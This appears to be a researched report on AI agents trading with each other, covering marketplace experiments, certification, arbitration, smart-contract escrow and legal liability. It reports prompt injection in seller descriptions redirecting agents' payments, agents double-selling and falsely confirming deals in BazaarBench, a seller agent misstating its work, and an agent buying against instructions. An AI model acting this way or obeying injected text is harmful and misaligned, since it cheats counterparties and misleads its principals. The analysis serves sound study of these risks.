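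When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In Microsoft's own summary, welfare with Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

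The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the rates were 60% and 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference. The order of search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

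If three sellers each ask a price drawn uniformly at random between 4 and 8, a buyer that accepts the first offer pays 6 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the lowest pays 5. The selection rates alone don't prove a loss like this, because a buyer loses nothing by accepting the first of several equally good offers. Welfare also fell as lists got longer, which is better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses contributed to the fall, but they did not test this separately.

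Some businesses in the experiment also wrote manipulative descriptions, which contained fake awards, invented customer numbers, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it but was vulnerable to the strongest injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator. A marketplace can remove such text before any agent reads it, which gives careless buyers another reason to prefer a marketplace.

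### Evidence from 2026

Studies of newer models have tested related problems but have not repeated Microsoft's test of whether it matters who answers first. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York and repeated each choice with the options in a different order. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that list order has little effect on strong models, but *PriceBench* did not test the timing of offers. By contrast, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the first option in AI shoppers.

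In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced later offers from both sides, even from traders who had no reason to follow it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent that pursued the first of three buyers because that buyer opened slightly higher, at $10.50. The agent never contacted another buyer with a budget of $40.11, and it captured 1.5% of the possible gain. After training, the agent offered its list price to all three buyers, sold for $32.50 and captured 84.7%. This is one example, but it suggests that training can make agents rely less on early offers.

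In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace that recorded deals without checking them. Five models each controlled 20 of the 100 agents for a week. Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of agreed sales, both sides confirmed completion even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers had never held.

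The simulated platform left sellers to manage their own stock, as many real ones do. A rule that reserved an item once a seller accepted an offer would have stopped much of the double selling. Sellers of contract summaries have no stock to reserve, so the marketplace would have to check their work instead.

### Checking the intermediary

An intermediary's interests can differ from those of the people who rely on it. A marketplace that keeps 5% of each sale earns 0.4 from a summary priced at 8 and 0.25 from one priced at 5, so it has a reason to rank expensive sellers first. Sellers may also pay it for a better position. If it can recognise which model is shopping, it can exploit how that model tends to choose. Kireyev found that, on identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393.

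A buyer's principal can remove some of this influence with ordinary code. The code can shuffle search results before the agent reads them, and hold back all offers until a deadline so the fastest seller has no advantage. It can't restore sellers the marketplace left out, so the buyer also has to search elsewhere from time to time.

Certifiers have a different conflict of interest, because the sellers they judge usually pay them. A certifier that is paid only when a seller passes loses its fee whenever one fails. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their reviews in advance, whether or not the client then hired them to issue a rating. This removes the direct reward for a good grade, but a certifier that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

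Having buyers pay instead is not clearly better. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate suggests low quality when sellers request certification, as in the unravelling argument, but is uninformative when buyers request it. A buyer-paid certifier also profits from keeping the market opaque, since buyers who can already judge quality don't need its certificates.

Because software is easy to copy, outsiders can test a certifier more cheaply than they could test an auditor. A buyers' association could submit 20 agents it knows are weak, under ordinary-looking names. A certifier that wrongly passes one weak agent in ten would have an 88% chance of passing at least one of them. If the certifier publishes its methods, a competitor can also repeat its tests on the same version of an agent. Both checks work badly if everyone relies on the same model to grade the answers.

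A certifier could also put up a deposit and compensate buyers when certified work turns out to be bad. It would then lose money by passing weak sellers, but someone independent would have to judge the work.

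## Private judges and self-executing contracts

When a seller breaks a promise, someone has to establish that it did and make it pay. Courts do both, but nobody will sue over a contract summary that cost 6. Medieval merchants who traded across borders had a similar problem, and an economic model shows how judges without police could have solved it. Smart contracts hold the money from the start, so nobody has to collect it, but someone still has to report whether the work was good.

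### Judges without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, imagine a market so large that no two traders ever meet twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders can't see how it went. A cheat's next partner therefore has no reason to treat it differently, so everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, whom they call the Law Merchant after the private commercial law of medieval Europe. Each trade now has six steps:

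1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to learn whether its partner has any unpaid awards on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating can complain, at a cost C, but only if it made a query first.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards the victim damages J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force it to pay.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid award.

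Traders deal honestly only with partners who have made a query and have no unpaid awards.

Each step must be worth its cost to the party that takes it. In the market for summaries, a careful seller earns 2 per order, a careless one earns 5, and a buyer gains 4 from careful work. Suppose a query costs each side 0.1, the seller fills one order at a time, and its discount factor d is 0.9.

- The seller pays an award if refusing would cost it more. Its future business is worth 1.9 × 0.9/0.1, or 17.1, so it will pay any award up to that amount.
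- The seller takes care if the award is at least 3, the extra profit from careless work.
- The buyer complains if the award is larger than the cost of complaining.
- The buyer makes a query if it costs less than 4, because a seller will cheat any buyer who has lost the right to complain.

Any award between 3 and 17.1 therefore keeps the seller honest, provided that a complaint costs less than the award. Milgrom and colleagues set the profit from honest trade at 1 and the profit from cheating an honest partner at α. Their general condition is

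(1 − Q)d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(α − 1, f(C)),

where f(J) is what it costs a cheat to pay an award of J. This can be more than J if, for example, a merchant has to sell land to raise the money. The system can survive very high costs. With d at 0.9, it still works if cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade, a query takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of every payment is lost on the way.

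The system depends on the rule that only traders who queried their partner's record can complain. Checking a record mostly benefits other people, because it helps punish cheats for what they did to someone else. Traders would skip the query to save the fee if their own right to complain didn't depend on it. When everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats, so traders pay for queries but never for complaints or awards.

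### Which costs software lowers

Software makes most of these steps cheaper, which widens the range of awards that work. An agent can look up unpaid awards on a public ledger for almost nothing, attach a full record of the exchange to its complaint, and pay an award in stablecoins without losing half of it.

But in the model, victims know at once that someone has cheated them, and the judge never makes a mistake. If only 5% of careless summaries lead to an award, the award has to be 60 to deter carelessness, just as a deposit would, and a seller whose future business is worth 17.1 will refuse to pay it. A deposit can exceed the value of the seller's future business because the seller hands over the money in advance. A seller that can start again under a new name at a cost of 1 won't even pay an award of more than 1. Milgrom and colleagues also acknowledge that the model doesn't fully account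 for trade outside a single centre. A seller with unpaid awards on one agent marketplace could move to another, unless the two share records.

The judge may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from a trader and threatens to falsely report an unpaid award if the trader refuses. If traders expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay repeatedly, they do better to refuse and miss one trade, and the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee. This holds if future trade is valuable enough relative to the gain from cheating once. They leave open what seems to be the hardest case, in which a guilty trader bribes the judge to hide an unpaid award. A public ledger would largely solve this, since anyone can read it and the judge can't delete entries, but it wouldn't stop a judge from selling verdicts.

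### The disputed history

Milgrom and colleagues were partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for merchants' cases. Public officials also used exclusion. In the 1280s, the wardens threatened to bar all citizens of Artois after a toll-keeper there imprisoned a merchant on his way to a fair. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that cheats were jailed at the fairs. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that private judges can work without the state.

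Another example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean who relied on overseas agents to sell their goods. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends his earlier argument that an agent who cheated one merchant lost business with the whole group. By his account, when word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader, had embezzled money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent.

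Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this. They argue that none of Greif's cases proves such a coalition existed. They also argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, though a network of trusted associates helped. Greif replies that he never denied the traders used courts, and that the sources his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie consider the surviving papers too unrepresentative to measure how often traders went to court.

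Both sides accept that reputation among associates mattered and that courts were available, so they disagree mainly about how much each mattered. The Maghribis were a recognisable group who wrote to each other constantly, and Greif estimates that about 15% of what they wrote concerned other traders' behaviour. A circle of firms that already know one another could probably copy this, but it would not work in an open registry because one owner can register under a hundred names.

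### What a smart contract can enforce

A smart contract can reliably enforce payments, deadlines and any other condition that a program can check, such as whether a zero-knowledge proof is valid. But it follows its code exactly, even where its programmers overlooked something.

The draft of ERC-8183, the escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, includes an example in which an agent exchanges one currency for another. The buyer's capital goes to the seller at the start, and the seller can't submit the job without depositing the new currency. But a seller could keep the capital and submit nothing. No step in the example returns the capital, so a buyer who provided 1,000 of capital and a fee of 5 would get back only the fee.

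Some contract terms are clear until an unexpected case comes up. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses smart contracts that rely on people to report what happened. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands unless someone disputes it within a set period. Holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. In 2025, people traded more than $200 million in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders voted "No", and many traders protested.

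Better drafting may not prevent such disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had led to disputes, and asked the models to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from later events and conflicting reports, and much less from the wording.

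Code also can't control what happens outside the blockchain. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes licences that agents can negotiate and sign without human help when they sell data to each other. A smart contract can collect the licence fee and distribute royalties that pass through the blockchain, but it can't stop a buyer from copying data that the licence describes as read-only. The licences therefore include fields for governing law and dispute resolution, which leave part of the enforcement to people.

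Whether a contract summary is complete is a matter of judgment, so a smart contract can only act on someone else's verdict.

### Who evaluates an ERC-8183 job

In ERC-8183, that verdict comes from the evaluator. The table follows a summary priced at 6.

| State of the job | Who can act | Where the 6 is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Buyer and seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays it in | With the buyer |
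| Funded | The seller submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job | In escrow |
| Submitted | Only the evaluator approves or rejects | In escrow |
| Completed | Nobody | With the seller, minus fees |
| Rejected or expired | Nobody | Back with the buyer |

The buyer, who names the evaluator, could secretly control it. The seller can see the evaluator's address and decline the job, but can learn little from the address about who controls the evaluator.

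In the sample code that accompanies the standard, the evaluator's fee comes out of the seller's payment, and only if the evaluator approves the work. At a fee of 5%, the evaluator earns 0.3 for approving a summary and nothing for rejecting it. If a proper check costs 4, an honest evaluator loses money on every job, while one that approves everything unread makes a profit. Buyers would eventually stop naming an evaluator that approves everything, but evaluation is itself a credence service, so they may take months to find out. An evaluator that rejects good work would appeal to dishonest buyers.

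Developers have suggested remedies in the public discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues. One would assign evaluators at random, weighted by deposits they can lose for bad verdicts, so that buyers can't choose a friendly one. A test version of one evaluation service, announced in the same discussion, replaced its percentage fee with a fixed fee per evaluation because small jobs brought in too little. A fixed fee that covered a check costing 4 would still equal two thirds of the price of a summary.

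Random assignment doesn't prevent every abuse. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that sellers can bribe evaluators, run their own, fill the candidate pool with fake identities (Sybils), or tamper with the assignment.

An evaluator can also harm the seller by doing nothing, since the buyer then gets a refund even for good work. Another survey, *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce. None fully guaranteed that approved work meets the agreed terms, and seven did so only partly or under extra assumptions. The survey also found that ERC-8183 was one of four systems that should have had a guaranteed way for good work to be accepted but didn't.

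*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes the opposite default. Work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a fixed period and posts a bond to match the seller's. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. This saves the cost of evaluating jobs that nobody disputes, but the seller still gets paid if the buyer misses a problem in that period. A company that discovered a missing clause months later would have no recourse except to damage the seller's reputation.

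### Committing by showing the code

Two firms might avoid judges by showing each other the programs that will act for them. Moshe Tennenholtz described programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. He called a pair of these programs a program equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its program. If two firms use such programs when they swap summaries, both are careful and each gains 6.

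This works only if each firm runs the program it displays. A firm that displays the careful program but secretly runs a careless one gains 9 instead of 6 if the swap goes undetected. Suppose that, with probability x, the other firm detects the swap before it acts and is then careless too, so each firm loses 1. Swapping then earns 9 − 10x on average, which is less than 6 only when x is above 0.3. A secure enclave can provide a way to detect the swap.

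Anyone can read a smart contract's code on the blockchain, which makes smart contracts seem ideal for this kind of commitment, but an administrator may still be able to change the terms. In the sample code published by Crapis and colleagues, an administrator can replace the program at any time and can raise the combined fees to 100% of the price after the seller has submitted its work. The standard that the code illustrates requires the buyer to state the price when it pays, so that the seller can't raise it at the last moment, but the code omits this check.

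Commitment by code is also weaker when reading a program doesn't reveal what it will do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents built on language models can lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in a prompt's wording. Two firms with identical prompts may therefore get one careful summary and one careless one. Prompts can still be useful evidence. In Erlei and Meub's simulated markets, one sentence in the prompt largely determined whether GPT-5.1 sellers cheated, so a buyer who could verify that sentence would have learned a lot. A firm commitment is better written into a short conventional program that controls the money and calls the language model only for the work itself.

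### AI systems as arbitrators

An AI arbitrator could make small disputes affordable. Finding a clause that was left out of the summary of a forty-page contract takes a lot of reading, but once a complaint names the clause, the arbitrator only has to check the contract and the summary for it. It is harder to decide whether the omission was serious. Reid and colleagues list law among the fields where agents struggle most, because only a qualified practitioner can check the work.

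Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes. They told each model to search the web only for information from before the UMA vote, asked it three times for the correct outcome, and compared its majority answer with the result of the vote.

| Model | Agreed with the vote | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
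| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o (search preview) | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The vote may be wrong, as the dispute over the suit suggests, so a model that disagreed with it may have been right. Wen and colleagues also don't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering "No", which could score well if most disputed events didn't happen. The newest of these models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. Still, the table shows that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. The search version of GPT-4o was much more likely than the ordinary version to give the same answer three times, but it agreed with the vote less often.

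If three arbitrators are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but this gain disappears if they use the same model and make the same mistakes. An arbitrator that shares a model with the seller may also overlook the omission that caused the complaint. An agreement to arbitrate should therefore specify which models may judge, as well as how many.

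The parties will also try to influence the arbitrator. Sun and colleagues define an evaluator as robust to persuasion if its report stays the same when a party describes the same facts in different words. A platform could test for this by rewording each side's statement and checking whether the verdict changes. A human judge hears a case once, but a party with access to the arbitrator's model could privately test thousands of versions of its argument and submit the one that wins most often. Keeping the choice of model secret until both sides have filed would make this harder.

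Appeals are useful only if they go to a different judge. An appeal to the same model would rarely change the outcome, since Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of disputes. Human reviewers cost far more than a summary is worth, so appeals to them make sense mainly for expensive jobs. ERC-8183 allows the evaluator to be a smart contract, so developers could build a panel and an appeal stage into it. The whole process would have to finish before the job's deadline.

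## Courts and liability for what agents agree

Private judges and smart contracts can usually pay out only money that the parties have already handed over. A court can make a company pay from its other assets, but it must first decide whether the agent's agreement binds the company.

### When two agents make a contract

A contract normally requires an intention to make a deal, which is hard to identify when no human knew about the deal. US law addressed this problem in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, so the necessary intention comes from the person who programs and uses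 it.

The U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010) contains the matching federal rule, which comes from E-SIGN, a 2000 statute. A court may not reject a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, provided that each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether an action is attributable depends on other law.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025), sets rules for attributing an agent's actions to a person. It expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. The parties can agree on how to attribute actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the agent to carry it out. Where this is unclear, a court looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, for example the one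 who deployed the agent, controlled its settings or benefited from the deal. These rules apply even if the outcome was unexpected.

In the contract summary example, the buyer agent's actions therefore count as the company's, and the seller agent's as the firm's, even if a third business hosts the model. The company or the firm may still have a claim against the host. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth text is meant to make enactment easier for member countries.

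Lawyers also compare AI agents with human ones, such as brokers and employees. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines the law on human agents with the economics of delegation. The legal comparison is inexact, since a human agent has to consent to the role and software can't, but the two raise similar problems. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt argues that the usual remedies for such gaps, which are well-designed pay, monitoring and punishment, may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

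### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on a deal that two programs made but no human would have. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market liquid. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders, which then lost access to outside prices. The list of offers on the exchange gradually emptied.

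The software of B2C2, a trading firm, needed a price to work from even if the list was empty, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04. On April 19, the exchange calculated from the few offers left that two customers could no longer repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades.

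Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it.

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2, for two reasons. First, the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. This was not a mistake about a term of the contract, since both programs had set the price as designed. Second, even if the mistake had been legally relevant, nobody at B2C2 had known of it.

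For the second reason, the court had to decide whose knowledge matters. The majority held that it is the programmer's when the program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The relevant period runs from when the programmer writes the program until the contract forms, so a trader who discovers the other side's error and leaves the program running to exploit it can't claim ignorance. The court then asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of that. Boonen had chosen the fallback mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown only on the morning after the trades.

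Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He regarded computers as tools that work under people's direction, and said the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, any such trader would have seen an obvious error.

The argument for the majority's rule is that traders need to know which deals are final. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court can refuse to cancel a deal when cancelling it would hurt an innocent third party.

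### Applying the case to language models

Nobody programs a language model to charge a particular price in a given situation. Suppose a buyer's agent means to offer 6 for a summary but offers 600, and the seller's agent recognises the slip and accepts at once. If the seller's firm had told its agent to watch for such slips, the majority's test would probably let the buyer's firm out of the contract. If nobody at the seller's firm had thought of it, no human knew about the mistake, and the buyer's firm might have to pay 600. A firm would then do better to give its agent a general instruction to maximise profit and avoid asking how it does so.

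Mance's test would cancel the sale in both cases. An optional article in UNCITRAL's Model Law would probably lead to the same result. It bars a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. But the parties can agree otherwise, and a platform's rule that all trades are final might count as such an agreement. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule on how to establish what the user of an automated system knew or intended, but left the question to judges.

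Mance's approach seems better for contract summaries. Buyers rarely resell them, so a refund is unlikely to hurt anybody else. The argument for finality is stronger for assets that agents resell within seconds.

### Exceeded limits, false statements and silence

Suppose the company allows its agent to spend up to 8 on a summary, but the agent agrees to pay 60. A human agent who exceeds instructions can still bind the principal if the principal gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had authority. The rules for automated systems lead to a similar result, so the company probably has to pay unless the seller should have known about the limit. A signed AP2 mandate helps if the seller can read it, because a seller that sees a limit of 8 has no good reason to believe the agent can agree to 60. But the seller may then charge 8 for every summary. A zero-knowledge proof that the price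 is within the limit could avoid this by keeping the limit secret.

A user's permission also doesn't bind outsiders. In March 2026, a US federal court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed, even though the customers had asked the agent to log in. By June the case was before an appeals court, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

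In another case, the seller agent claims to make three passes over every contract but makes only one, though nobody at the firm told it to lie. In most common-law countries, a buyer can usually undo a contract that it made because of a false statement about an important fact, even if the speaker honestly believed the statement. The buyer therefore doesn't have to prove what anyone at the firm knew, as it would for a claim of fraud. The firm can't blame its software either. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

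Prompt injection is harder to fit into these rules than other kinds of deception. If the seller hides an instruction to pay 60 in its product description and the buyer agent obeys, the seller may have made no false statement. UNCITRAL's optional article would probably still protect the company, because the seller knows that the company does not expect its agent to follow such an instruction.

Finally, the seller agent's logs may show that it drops clauses from long contracts, though it has told neither the buyer nor its own principal. Courts often treat what a human agent knows as known to the principal, but it is unclear whether they would do the same for a log file nobody has read. Even if they did, the seller might not be liable, because sellers can often stay silent about defects they know of. In an English case of 1871 that the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses, a racehorse trainer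 bought new oats believing they were old. The judges held that a seller who merely fails to correct such a belief has not committed fraud, and the buyer is bound by the contract.

The buyer agent can protect its principal by asking for an express promise, for example that the summary lists every renewal clause. If a clause is missing, the firm that made the promise has broken the contract whatever anyone knew, so the promise protects the buyer better than any rule about what agents know. Where liability does depend on knowledge, a firm can't safely avoid it by refusing to read its logs, because the Singapore judges treat deliberate blindness to the obvious as actual knowledge.

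### Who has to pay

When a bad summary causes a loss, several parties might have prevented it, but each could see only part of the problem.

| Party | What it could see or prevent | Most likely claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that bought the summary | Could set limits, ask for promises or read the contract | None, but it bears any loss it can't recover |
| The firm that deployed the seller agent | Knows its tests and complaints, and chooses the model and the number of passes | Breach of contract or a false statement |
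| The model's developer | Could find flaws that affect many firms, but may not know how each one uses the model | Product liability or negligence |
| The marketplace | Sees complaints about all sellers and decides which to show | Breach of its own promises to buyers |
| The payment provider | Sees the authorisation and the amount, but not the work | Refund of an unauthorised payment |

The firm is the natural defendant because it made the promise. Claims against the developer are harder. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on the theory that its product was defective. But US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and a bad summary rarely causes any other kind of loss.

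Some laws and court rulings make it harder for firms to shift blame for harm involving AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a judge allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that the software had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable along with its customers. Firms and their suppliers can agree on who pays, but such agreements don't bind consumers or regulators.

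The amount of damages matters as much as who pays them. Suppose the missing clause costs the company 3,000. If courts award the full loss and at least one careless summary in 1,000 leads to an award, the firm gains nothing from careless work, because 3,000/1,000 equals the extra profit of 3. If the firm's standard terms limit damages to the price of 6, half of all careless summaries would have to lead to an award, but nobody would sue to recover 6. Courts can therefore deter careless work on cheap services even if lawsuits are rare, but a limit on damages removes nearly all of this effect. A buyer agent that compares only prices will probably miss such a limit.

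Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests placing losses on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips, by charging certain counterfeit fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted the chips. With AI agents, which party can prevent a loss most cheaply depends on the fault. If 500 firms use a model that overlooks the same type of clause, each could discover the flaw with a test costing 400, or 200,000 in total, while the developer could run the test once. But only the firm can prevent a loss that comes from its own choice to make one pass instead of three.

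This rule is hard to apply when nobody can tell which fault caused the loss. Each party would argue that another could have prevented the loss more cheaply, and the evidence may be in records that only the firm or the developer holds. Wagman therefore wants to settle in advance who bears the loss. She points out that companies are writing the payment protocols themselves and that each would prefer someone else to bear it.

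### Agents without assets

An AI agent has no legal personality under US law, so it can't own property or owe a debt, and a court can't make it pay damages (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026, summarizing a law firm's analysis). An agent may control a wallet holding thousands of dollars, but the money belongs to somebody else.

Damages deter people and companies because they have something to lose, so they are a weak deterrent for a company that owns very little. Suppose a firm with assets of 500 fills 1,000 orders carelessly before the first complaint. It gains an extra 3,000 and can lose at most 500, however large the award. An agent with no assets can lose nothing. Even if it had assets, an award would change its behaviour only if its model or instructions made it try to avoid such losses. Damages therefore have to fall on someone who can change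 the agent or switch it off.

Some scholars would let agents hold assets or give them legal status. Kolt traces this debate to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum. One reason is that victims may be unable to find a principal, for instance when an agent keeps trading from a blockchain wallet after its owner has disappeared. If the agent held assets in its own name, a court would have something to seize. Legal status might also simplify disputes in which several vendors' agents work in a chain, since the victim could sue the agent that made the promise and leave it to recover the money from the others.

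The main objection is that owners could use agents to escape liability. A firm could keep the profits and leave an agent with almost no assets liable for the losses. A minimum capital requirement would limit this, but the agent would need about as much capital for each open order as a seller would otherwise post as a deposit. A deposit also requires no change in anyone's legal status.

Legal status for agents could cover harm to outsiders who never traded with them, which most deposits can't do. But an owner can already run an agent through a limited company, which has assets, can be sued and has human directors. The case for a new kind of legal person therefore looks weak unless many agents operate without an identifiable owner. UNCITRAL also rejects legal personhood for automated systems in contracting and treats them as tools with no will of their own.

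### Disputing a payment

Most buyers with a complaint will go to their bank or card company long before they consider a court. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a login permission that the user granted weeks earlier and that still covers purchases.

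AP2 could settle this dispute, because a purchase requires a signed mandate. If the user never signed a mandate covering the shirt, the retailer can't show that the user authorised the order. But if the user had earlier signed a general mandate for clothing under $30, the purchase would look valid, and the instruction not to buy might appear only in the provider's records.

AP2 helps even less when the agent has authority but uses it badly. Wagman describes an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. AP2's signatures can't prove that the agent understood the user's wishes or was free of outside incentives.

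Existing US protections for consumers were written for stolen cards and missing parcels, and they apply unevenly to such cases.

| What went wrong | What an AP2 record can show | Protection for a US consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent's key | A valid signature, but not who used the key | Credit card users lose at most $50, and users of bank transfers usually lose little if they report it quickly |
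| The agent exceeded a signed limit | An order outside the limit | Fairly strong for credit cards, weaker for bank transfers |
| The seller delivered nothing | What the agent ordered, but not whether it arrived | Credit card users can dispute the charge |
| The seller did poor work | The agreed item and price | Credit card users can sometimes withhold payment, but generally only for purchases above $50 |
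| The agent chose badly within its limits | A valid purchase | Usually none beyond the seller's own returns policy |

The difference in the second row comes from how the law defines an unauthorised payment. Whether a credit card payment is authorised depends on whether the person who used the card had real or apparent authority. An electronic transfer from a bank account generally counts as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Both rules refer to payments by a person other than the customer. Software is not a person, so a bank could argue that any payment the agent makes is the customer's own.

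Most of these protections don't cover the company that bought the contract summary, because it is a business. For business transfers, US law generally lets a bank treat a payment as authorised if it passed a commercially reasonable security check that the customer had agreed to. An AP2 signature could serve as such a check, and would then protect the bank more than the company. A stablecoin payment through x402 has no built-in dispute process.

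According to Wagman, as of late November 2026 no rule determines who bears the loss from an agent's bad judgment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched that month, avoids part of the problem by asking the user to approve every purchase. This lets users catch mistakes but makes it harder for them to complain about a purchase they approved. Wagman expects the approval step to disappear as agents become more independent.

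In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user has authorized an agent. As Fortune notes, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's request to the retailer's order and the final charge.

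Wagman proposes that mandates record more of what the user wants, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The booking agent would then have broken a signed condition, and the user would have evidence of it. Someone still has to turn the user's wishes into conditions software can check. If the agent does this badly and the user approves the result without reading it closely, the signed record will count against the user.

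## Insurance and the insurer as supervisor

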